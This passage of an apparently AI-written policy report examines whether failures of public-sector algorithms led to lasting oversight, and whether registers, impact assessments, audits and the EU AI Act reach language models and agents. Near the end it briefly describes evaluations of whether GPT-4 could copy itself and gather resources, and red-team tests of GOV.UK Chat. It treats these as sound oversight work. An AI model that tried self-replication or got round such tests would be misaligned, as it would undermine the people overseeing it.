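| Dutch algorithm department | Regulatory capacity | Yes | No | Yes | None known |
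| Australian Ombudsman's new money and powers | Regulatory capacity | Yes | Partly | Yes | Exposed delays, not the original fault |
| Australian tribunal's referrals | Regulatory capacity | Yes | Partly | Once | Referred one problem, no inquiry |
| Michigan ruling on damages | Regulatory capacity | Yes | Yes | None known | None known |
| Detroit's arrest rules | Regulatory capacity | Court enforcement until June 2028 | Yes | No | Audit unpublished |
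| Los Angeles approval rule | Regulatory capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Dutch algorithm register | Self-description | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | None known |
| US label for hospital prediction tools | Self-description | Until 28 December 2026 | Yes | Yes | None known |
| British police checklist | Self-description | Yes | No | Recommended to all forces | None known |

The table includes only failures that left oversight behind, so it overstates how often failures produce oversight. It omits Watson for Oncology, which left none.

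### Patterns by kind and sector

Eleven of the sixteen arrangements have no end date, but only two have clearly found a fault in another system, and both are audits. The auditors compared OxRec with the original research and the sepsis model with patients' outcomes, rather than relying on what the systems' owners had written.

None of the three kinds of self-description has a known success of this sort, since owners cannot describe faults they don't know about.

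Data governance worked best when it controlled access physically, as with Foresight. Incident records are the weakest kind of oversight. IBM never published its unsafe recommendations and Detroit has not published its audit, so other organisations have had to rely on journalists and court papers. New regulatory capacity has mostly survived, but regulators have often made their most useful findings using powers they already had.

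Oversight also differs by sector. Welfare scandals led to the most new institutions, yet the agencies involved in the scandals still broke the law years later. Policing has some of the strictest rules, but each applies to only one city. American hospitals have the best record of testing but are about to lose the federal rule that supported it. Lending began with the strongest law, but federal regulators have since narrowed it, so oversight now depends more on state settlements such as Earnest's.

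### Five explanations

The presence of an investigator with legal powers explains the OxRec finding well. The Dutch inspectorate already existed, so it could examine the probation service's tools as soon as it had a method. This explanation fits the sepsis model worst, because the researchers had no power over Epic and their own hospital's records were enough. Legal powers are also useless if nobody exercises them, as the Australian Ombudsman showed in 2017. Oversight seems to depend on access to the evidence, and legal power is one way to get it.

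Binding rules mattered most in Detroit. Michael Oliver settled for money, while Robert Williams obtained rules that a court can enforce, and facial recognition searches fell sharply. The hospital label gives the least support to the idea that binding rules last. It bound software companies and will have lasted two years, while local testing continues even though no federal rule requires it. A binding rule makes compliance more likely, but a government can repeal it, and it helps people find faults only if it requires somebody to look for them.

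Public ownership seems to help explain why Robodebt was followed by a Royal Commission, a new tribunal and a stronger Ombudsman. Ministers had to answer for the agency in a way that IBM's managers never had to for Watson. But Earnest, a private lender, now has stricter testing duties than most of the public bodies in the table, because Massachusetts had a law it could enforce against the company.

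The Dutch childcare scandal is the clearest case of numerous victims producing political change. Among the results of the financial harm, Frimpong cites Amnesty International's finding that youth services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. Few governments could have ignored removals on that scale. Williams's case fits this pattern worst, since one man, backed by the ACLU, obtained tighter limits on police than many larger groups obtained on the agencies that harmed them. But the claim on behalf of 1.6 million Royal Free patients failed. Organisation appears to matter more than the number of victims.

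Lasting political support best explains what happened to the hospital label, which ended when federal health officials decided that its costs outweighed its benefits. It explains much less in Australia, where ministers have supported a legal framework for automated decisions since 2023 without producing one, because a government can support an idea indefinitely if it doesn't have to act on it.

The two clear successes were the inspectorate and the hospital researchers. Both had the evidence, the skill to test it and enough independence to report a bad result, though only the inspectorate had official powers.

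### How a crisis opens the way for reform

Political scientists have a well-known explanation for why reforms cluster after disasters, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces to a 1984 book by John Kingdon. Kingdon described three separate streams: problems competing for attention, policies already proposed as solutions, and politics, including the party balance and public mood. Reform becomes possible when someone joins the three during a short "window of opportunity". A crisis can open the window by drawing attention to a problem.

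Kingdon called such a crisis a focusing event but defined it loosely. Birkland's *After Disaster* narrowed the idea through a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms or threatens a particular place or community, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. Such an event is only "potential" because many disasters change nothing, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will lead to change.

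Most failures of automated systems don't fit this definition well. Robodebt raised false debts for years, and OxRec's swapped formulas went unnoticed for seven years. The British exam results of 2020 fit much better, because students around the world received them on the same day and the exam board quickly backed down. Johnson and colleagues similarly found that some owners abandoned a harmful algorithm within hours of its discovery, while others kept theirs for years. They found that public awareness and visible criticism helped explain the difference.

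Slow failures can still lead to reform. DeLeo and colleagues report research suggesting that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for reform, and that experience accumulates from repeated events and from neighbouring places. The Dutch case is closer to this pattern, because rulings, press reports and parliamentary inquiries built up before the cabinet fell.

The chance to introduce oversight lasts roughly as long as the public and the press are paying attention, so it may pass before anyone has worked out what went wrong. The Royal Commission on Robodebt, for example, reported more than three years after the Federal Court's ruling.

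DeLeo and colleagues also warn that a new law does not prove a government has learned anything, since many such laws only give more money to existing programmes. They distinguish learning about policy tools from learning about the problem itself. The Dutch register is a new tool, while the State Commission's question of whether the state should profile people at all concerns the problem. The government has been far slower to answer that question.

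### The American drug law of 1938

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is one of the best-known examples of a disaster strengthening a regulator, though the details suggest that the disaster played a smaller role than short accounts imply.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which the law did not require. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's magazine, reports that more than 100 people died.

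The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the medicine, and they retrieved over 234 of the 240 gallons. The agency could legally seize it only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution", and "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

Congress passed the new act the following June. But a senator had introduced the original bill in June 1933, more than four years before the deaths. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, describes a long fight over how strong the law would be, with seldom any reason to doubt that some law would pass. Cavers had helped draft the bill and admits to being biased. Ballentine gives the deaths more weight, because the bill had stalled by 1937, and the economist Marc Law considers the public outcry critical in breaking the deadlock.

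They agree that because of the deaths, the new act required a manufacturer to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. According to Law, earlier bills had no such requirement, and Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of them. The deaths therefore changed what the law required, and probably also when it passed.

The poisonings helped pass the clause that addressed that kind of disaster but did little for the rest of the bill. The bill's supporters had wanted the FDA to control drug advertising, but in early 1938, only months after the poisonings, Congress gave that job to the Federal Trade Commission, as many drug makers preferred. The House also rejected stronger penalties for false advertisements. Apple growers, who worried about limits on pesticide residue, kept fighting for more power to challenge the FDA's rules in court.

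Officials also worked to create an opportunity for reform. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, describes how the agency took reporters along as its staff raced to seize bottles of the drug. The agriculture secretary distributed photographs of a six-year-old girl who had died. The agency then argued that no new drug should go on sale without government approval.

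Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the 1938 act to examine what they call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event angers the public and elected officials respond by regulating. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, quote their complaint that this idea is so widely held among scholars that it "remains virtually unexamined". A law that follows a disaster may have had other causes, and even if the disaster did lead to the law, the order of events doesn't show how. The causes of the 1938 act included the deaths, a bill already before Congress and a determined agency, and the approval requirement probably would not have passed that year without all three.

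The act's later record is also disputed. Ballentine credits the approval requirement with saving the country from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe around 1960. The Cato Institute (2024) cites drug researchers who argue that even the stricter testing rules Congress adopted in 1962 would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because tests on the usual laboratory animals would not have revealed the danger. This is a fair criticism of the tests, but it matters less for the approval power, which let the FDA hold the drug back while evidence from Europe accumulated.

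Australia's employment department already had a draft of the Digital Protections Framework when the Royal Commission reported. In Kingdon's terms, a solution was ready when the window opened, but the department postponed it. The department could have followed the example of Congress, which in 1938 added the lesson of the disaster to a bill it already had.

### Rules that leave practice alone

A less hopeful theory is that organisations respond to scandal by adopting rules that outsiders can see, because these restore trust, while staff keep working much as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, and it need not involve bad faith. A manager can publish a policy in a week, but retraining staff and rebuilding software take years, and to outsiders the policy may look like the whole reform.

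*Policy Shock*, a book on regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, finds that responses to a crisis range from "cosmetically masking inaction" to tighter standards. Frimpong similarly warns that AI audits become symbolic if nobody has to act on them.

The theory fits the Dutch register well, because officials filled in the easy fields and often left the impact assessment field empty. It also fits the benefits agency, which kept using a criticised algorithm without registering it.

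The idea that organisations reform only for appearances fits less well where the reform was a burden, because an organisation with that aim would have looked for something easier. The Dutch probation service stopped using OxRec, which it had relied on heavily. Detroit's police gave up most of their facial recognition searches. Epic rebuilt a model that hundreds of hospitals had already accepted.

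The two theories are compatible, because one is mostly about when rules appear and the other about what happens to them afterwards. A crisis pushes a government to act quickly, and the quickest actions often change the least. This would explain why so many arrangements in the table have survived even though few have found anything. A useful test of a reform is whether it has ever stopped an official from doing something they wanted to do.

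### Canada and Helsinki

Good oversight can develop without a scandal at home. The best example is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. No domestic scandal over an automated decision system is known to have prompted it.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they put a system into use, publish the results, and update them when the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers produce a score that sets the system's impact level, which determines the safeguards the department must apply.

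Australia's system for job seekers lacked something close to that last duty in 2022. The Canadian wording would not quite have covered the fault, because the law had changed, not the system, but a scheduled review might have caught it.

Compliance was poor at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a *Globe and Mail* report that officials had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board, the body behind the directive. Use has since spread. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the national police had each assessed systems. The government has also maintained the directive, amending it after a third review and starting a fourth by early 2025.

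Canada therefore does well on the first three of the four questions, since its directive exists, binds departments and applies to many systems. There is no clear public evidence that the directive has found or stopped a fault, and departments answer the questionnaire about their own systems, so their answers may be unreliable. Even so, Canada made publication compulsory in 2019, evidently without needing a scandal first, while the Netherlands still mostly encourages it and Australia has no comparable law.

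Helsinki opened a public register of its AI systems in September 2020, also without a known scandal over any of them. This is weaker evidence, because a city gives up little by listing systems it is happy to describe. But it does show that having a register is a poor sign that a government has learned from failure, since governments can adopt one for other reasons, such as wanting to appear open or modern.

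However, officials in both places could have known about failures elsewhere. By April 2019, Michigan had reviewed MiDAS's false fraud findings and the Australian Ombudsman had investigated Robodebt. Canadian officials may have learned from such cases, as DeLeo and colleagues describe governments learning from their neighbours. Canada's example shows that a country does not need its own disaster to introduce oversight, but not what officials would have done if no such system had ever failed anywhere.

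### How little the cases can prove

Results are similarly mixed in other areas of regulation. Balleisen and colleagues point out that some crises in the United States, perhaps including mass shootings and Hurricane Katrina, led to no significant change in regulation, while no crisis preceded the Acid Rain Program of 1990. So failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for reform. It may still make reform more likely, but that is much harder to establish.

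Balleisen and colleagues mostly studied crises that were followed by regulation, because they wanted to know how regulation changed. Their sample therefore cannot show how often crises lead to reform. The AI cases are similarly biased towards failures that led to inquiries and lawsuits.

The cases are also too few to separate the explanations. Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but there are only about a dozen cases, and several are not clearly failures. The cases are not independent either. Michigan's two scandals happened under the same state courts. The hospital label and the federal credit rule both fell in 2026 under the same administration, so they are closer to one piece of evidence about political support than to two.

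Studying a comparison group would help more than studying another famous scandal. Researchers could start with the agencies that used or piloted roughly 40 of the cancelled systems on Redden and colleagues' list, find similar agencies that had no such failure, and ask the four questions about both groups. If the agencies that had a failure now test their systems more often and find more faults than the others, the failures probably taught them something. Redden and colleagues finished their search six years ago, which is long enough for a temporary reform to have disappeared.

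## Whether the older oversight reaches more capable AI

Nearly all the systems described so far each did one job. OxRec estimated the chance of reoffending and the Epic model estimated the risk of sepsis, so an auditor knew what the output meant and could compare it with what happened. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do thousands of jobs that its maker never specified. An AI agent built on such a model can also search records, send letters and fill in forms.

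More capable AI is harder to oversee. No single test covers every use of a model, and the developer may update it several times a year. The developer is usually a distant company that the agency using the model cannot inspect. An AI agent can also take actions, so its mistake can stop a payment before anyone has read the output.

### From reading letters to handling claims

British benefits officials already use language models. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scans about 25,000 letters a day for signs that the writer may need urgent help, according to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an entry in the British algorithm register. The scanner uses BART, a language model from Facebook's AI lab that is small by current standards. Developers write a sentence for each theme, such as "this letter is about financial hardship", and the model estimates how likely the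 sentence is to follow from the letter. If the estimate passes a threshold, the letter goes on a daily list for staff to check.

In principle, this method needs no training on benefit letters, which makes it easy to adapt and also hard to oversee. If someone replaced "financial hardship" with "undeclared income", the same model would screen for fraud instead.

GOV.UK Chat, built by the Government Digital Service (GDS), is a more capable system that answers the public's questions from official guidance. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions on subjects including benefits (GDS, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). Anthropic, which supplies GOV.UK Chat's language model, is also working with the government on an agent that will guide people through official processes, starting with finding work. But in April 2026 a minister told parliament that generative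 AI was not directly helping people make benefit claims (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

Suppose the department combined these functions in a claims agent that read a person's letters, asked for missing evidence and decided whether to pay. The table shows how much four of the older oversight tools would help.

| Tool | Where it still works | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
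| Register entry | Identifies the system and its model | Staff find uses that no entry mentions |
| Impact assessment | The model and its task stay the same | The developer updates the model, or the agency gives it new powers |
| Local validation | People can check a fixed set of labels | Answers are open-ended, or errors build up over many steps |
| Bias audit | Each person gets one score or label | Unequal treatment is spread over many small actions |

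### Register entries and impact assessments

A register entry can be very useful when a system uses a language model. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, the chatbot's October 2025 entry, gives the exact model version, a May 2025 release of Claude Sonnet 4. If researchers later found a fault in that version, anyone could see that the chatbot might have it too. But in the letter scanner's entry, officials answered the question about the model's version with "N/A".

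The British register is mandatory across central government, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). But the government defines a tool as something that "supports or solves a specific problem", which describes a letter scanner much better than a general chatbot. In May 2025 DWP lifted its ban on staff using ChatGPT and similar tools (Trendall, 2025, *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools*). DWP's security policy requires a register entry for any AI tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. That might cover a caseworker who uses a chatbot to interpret the rules on a difficult claim, rather than just to tidy up an email, but managers would first have to know about it.

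Older transparency law can help here. DWP refused a freedom of information request about its AI tools, saying it planned to publish the details in the register. In September 2025 the information regulator, the ICO, ruled that this was not a valid reason to withhold them (*Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2025).

Language models also appear in the Dutch Algorithm Register. In May 2026 the register listed a system that can use one to sort citizens' objections to official decisions. Officials had marked the system as in use but left the impact assessment field blank. They did report a data protection assessment for another registered tool, which summarises past opinions on objections for government lawyers.

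An impact assessment describes a system at one moment. GDS finished its data protection assessment of GOV.UK Chat in September 2025, and it is a good guide as long as the chatbot uses the same model for the same purpose. In Australia's job seekers' system, the software stayed the same after the law changed. A bought language model raises the opposite problem, because the software can change while the law and the paperwork stay the same.

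GDS reduces this risk by naming a fixed version and watching for updates, but developers eventually retire old versions. An agency should therefore treat a new model version as a new system and assess it again. It should also reassess the system when it gives an agent a new power, such as suspending a payment, even if the model has not changed.

### Testing accuracy and bias

Local validation, which exposed the weakness of the Epic sepsis model, also suits the letter scanner because the scanner chooses from a fixed list of themes. Staff can read a letter, choose a theme themselves and compare their choice with the scanner's.

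The department's first tests were limited. They used at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. Even 15 correct answers out of 15 would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 18 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Invented letters may also be easier to classify than real ones, and Watson for Oncology's invented patients had the same weakness. The department did better after launch, when staff reviewed the output daily and adjusted the thresholds. But as with the Dutch risk models, staff also need to check a random sample of the cases the scanner did not flag.

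GOV.UK Chat has no fixed list of answers, so GDS wrote ideal answers to sample questions and compared the chatbot's answers with them. It used language models for some of the marking, had people check answers by hand, and tried to provoke bad ones. This is still local validation, but it covers only the kinds of question the testers thought of.

A claims agent would be even harder, because small errors add up. If it took ten steps on each claim and got each step right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, about one claim in ten would contain a mistake. Testers would need to run the agent on fictional claims from start to finish, in a copy of the benefits system where it could not stop real payments.

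Bias audits are easiest when a model gives everyone a score. DWP used such a model to assess the risk of fraud or error in almost a million requests a year for Universal Credit advances. Computer Weekly reported that internal documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch showed "consistent, statistically significant bias". The department's analysts could find the bias by comparing results between groups.

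The letter scanner removes personal details before the model reads a letter. This protects privacy but doesn't guarantee a fair result, since the model may be worse at understanding people who write in a second language. An auditor could test for this only by linking a sample of letters to information about their writers.

An agent might treat people unfairly in the steps it takes before a decision, rather than in the decision itself. Dutch benefits staff sent reminders to some groups of parents much more often than others before cutting their payments. An agent could develop a similar pattern, and an audit of its final decisions might not explain it. But an agent can keep a complete log of the reminders it sends, so an auditor could count them in an afternoon, whereas the Dutch agency had to read 2,400 files.

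### Regulators applying the powers they have

Health regulators have started to apply their existing rules to language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first medical software to use a language model that deals directly with patients. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both accounts could be right if UpDoc had clearance but was not yet selling the product.

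The FDA doubts that its usual tests are enough for generative AI devices. In an August 2026 discussion paper, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, it warns that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". It suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with standard tests and then in clinical use. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the requirements would depend on how much the task matters to the patient's health and how independently the software acts. This is a sensible way to handle a model with many uses, because regulators could apply light checks to a model when it books appointments and strict ones when the same model adjusts a drug dose.

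The paper also considers developers whose general-purpose models are built into other companies' devices. Such a developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about its model, which the agency could consult when reviewing a device that uses it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. That puts the responsibility in the right place, but a device maker may struggle to explain a fault in a model it did not build, and the arrangement will not help if the developer declines to take part.

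None of this is policy yet, and the FDA has not settled whether its existing legal powers are enough, according to the law firm WSGR. Meanwhile, the health department's HTI-5 rule is removing the information label from hospital prediction tools, so a hospital may soon know less about an older, simpler model than the FDA would know about a new one.

Data protection regulators acted earlier. According to a Dutch government letter to parliament, both the Italian regulator and the Dutch one, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took action over ChatGPT. The AP later examined the voting advice that chatbots gave before the 2025 Dutch election and concluded that the chatbots were a risk to reliable information during elections. The AP department that wrote the report was created in 2023, partly because of a welfare scandal, and now also monitors general-purpose models. In the report, it warns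 that agents need new kinds of control because they can make mistakes with larger effects or take unwanted actions.

### The AI Act's delayed rules

The EU's AI Act tries to cover old and new systems in one law. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

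The Act's newer chapter, which sets duties for makers of general-purpose models, took effect first, in August 2025. The main rules for high-risk uses, such as assessing loan applications, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, as Euronews (2025) reported. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. The systems most like those that failed in welfare, policing and lending will therefore be among the last that the Act covers.

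The delay will also exempt some systems for longer. If a company puts a credit-scoring system on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption favours old models that nobody updates. Regulators will also have to decide how much a language model can change before the change counts as significant.

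The Act gives older bodies new work. A draft Dutch law would make the AP a supervisor of high-risk systems. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to get documents about such systems through the supervisors, and will keep any powers they already have to request them directly from companies.

The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for general-purpose models. It also generally supervises systems that a company builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other systems and most of the organisations that use them. If a Dutch contractor built a claims agent on an American company's model, the AP would probably supervise the contractor and the benefits agency, while only the AI Office could supervise the model.

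Someone investigating a wrongly refused claim might therefore need help from both. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is a long time for a claimant without income, so the national authority should be able to order the agency to suspend the system in the meantime.

### Is OxRec AI?

The Act applies only to AI systems, and the Dutch probation service and its inspectors disagree about whether OxRec is one. If it is, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute.

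Under the Act, an AI system must be able to infer from its input how to produce its output. OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. OxRec's designers chose the risk factors, and the method calculated each one's weight from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The inspectors consider this machine learning because the weights came from past cases with known outcomes. They decided that three other risk tools, for men convicted of sex offences, were not AI because people had written the scoring rules.

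There is a reasonable argument against counting OxRec as AI. Training a neural network sets the weights and also determines which factors matter in combination, whereas OxRec's designers fixed its structure in advance. And if every statistical formula with weights learned from data is AI, the Act will cover much ordinary work in medicine, education and finance. But spam filters often use methods about as simple as OxRec's, and computer scientists routinely call those methods machine learning.

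Bijlsma and colleagues think that both answers have serious problems. A broad definition could turn the Act into a law on statistics, while a narrow one could exclude scores that affect whether someone goes to prison. They also doubt the inspectors' distinction, since the three other tools rest on statistical research too. The Commission's guidelines favour a broad reading but are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

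The inspectors have the better case on OxRec, because the Act lists predicting reoffending as a high-risk use, and it would be odd if the best-known Dutch example fell outside. The dispute shows how poorly the word "AI" identifies dangerous software, since OxRec's swapped formulas would have done the same harm whether or not it counts as AI. The *GenAI compliance FAQ* from the Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK) places systems that run purely on rules written by people outside the Act's definition, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. The AP also found that organisations often label AI systems as mere algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026).

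### Where the oversight of frontier models came from

Most of the organisations that check the most advanced models, often called frontier models, did not grow out of failed deployments. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Its mission, according to its founding paper, was to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. It was set up to do research and testing, without a regulator's powers, and it recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

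METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grew out of a research group concerned with keeping future AI under human control. In one of its first reviews, METR tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that the versions it examined could not. Developers' safety frameworks also started from concerns about future dangers. Anthropic based the risk levels in its 2023 framework on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

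In these cases, as far as is known, the staff and methods came from AI companies, safety research and biosafety, with no clear link to a failure in welfare, policing, medicine or lending. Those failures could still have had an indirect influence. Some of the people involved surely knew about the earlier scandals, and outside audits of algorithms were a familiar idea well before 2023.

Europe's oversight of frontier models is more closely connected to the older kind, because legislators added it to a law on high-risk uses. When the AI Office supervises systems built on general-purpose models, it also has the powers of ordinary product safety authorities. But the law on high-risk uses was not necessarily a response to failures, and product safety rules are much older than the scandals over algorithms.

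Methods have also passed in the other direction. The AI Security Institute helped GDS test whether users could trick GOV.UK Chat into misbehaving. The chatbot proved resilient overall, although the tests could not guarantee that every attempt would fail. A benefits office has little experience of this kind of attack, so the institute's help could be more useful to it than another form to complete. Benefits staff, however, know how a delayed payment can lead to eviction, a risk that an expert on dangerous capabilities might not think to test for.

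### Are smaller failures useful warnings?

A "warning shot" is a failure serious enough to alarm people but limited enough for society to recover from. Some people expect such failures to prepare institutions for worse ones. They argue that the failure makes a danger concrete, governments respond by developing new powers and skills, and these then work against larger dangers. The last step is the hardest to establish, since a government can learn to prevent one kind of failure without being any better prepared for another.

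The history of the FDA supports the argument. After the poisonings of 1937, Congress let the agency review new drugs before sale, and later gave it similar powers over medical devices. Those powers are now the starting point for regulating language models that treat patients. But the process took almost 90 years, and AI agents may be in common use long before regulators finish adapting to them.

Until July 2026, the AI Act let only the developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic background, to check for bias. In a more recent example of older oversight reaching newer AI, the Digital Omnibus extended this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to the makers and users of other AI systems and models. Legislators gave biased tools for assessing permit and licence applications as one reason. Auditors of general-purpose models can therefore use a rule prompted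 partly by problems with risk scores, although the law still doesn't require anyone outside the high-risk category to check for bias.

Critics of the argument can reply that governments prepare for the last failure. After "nudification" apps had spread widely, the same regulation that delayed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban was a fast response to a serious harm, but it covers only realistic images of identifiable people and sexual images of children, so it would not apply to an agent that wrongly stopped people's benefits. It also requires developers of general image tools to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round their safeguards. Legislators could extend that duty to other dangers before each one causes a scandal.

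Another objection is that people may get used to scandals if they keep happening. In a February 2026 report, the AP asked the incoming Dutch government to keep its attention on responsible AI, and found that the rush to adopt AI was leaving too little room for supervision. But it also rated Dutch society's trust in, attention to and knowledge of algorithms as "on course". The Dutch evidence therefore suggests that governments lose interest sooner than the public does.

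The most serious objection is that governments may weaken oversight to help their companies compete, no matter how many warnings they have had. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters of the Omnibus spoke of "protecting Europe's competitiveness". The regulation also weakened organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only requires organisations to take steps to support this understanding.

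The delay was due partly to late technical standards, not only to competition. The standards were meant to give companies a way to show that they complied with the high-risk rules, and enforcement would have been difficult without them. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard had appeared by October 2026. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly bought itself time.

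December 2027 will be a better test because the Omnibus requires the Commission to have the supporting measures ready by then. A second postponement would be much harder to blame on missing standards.
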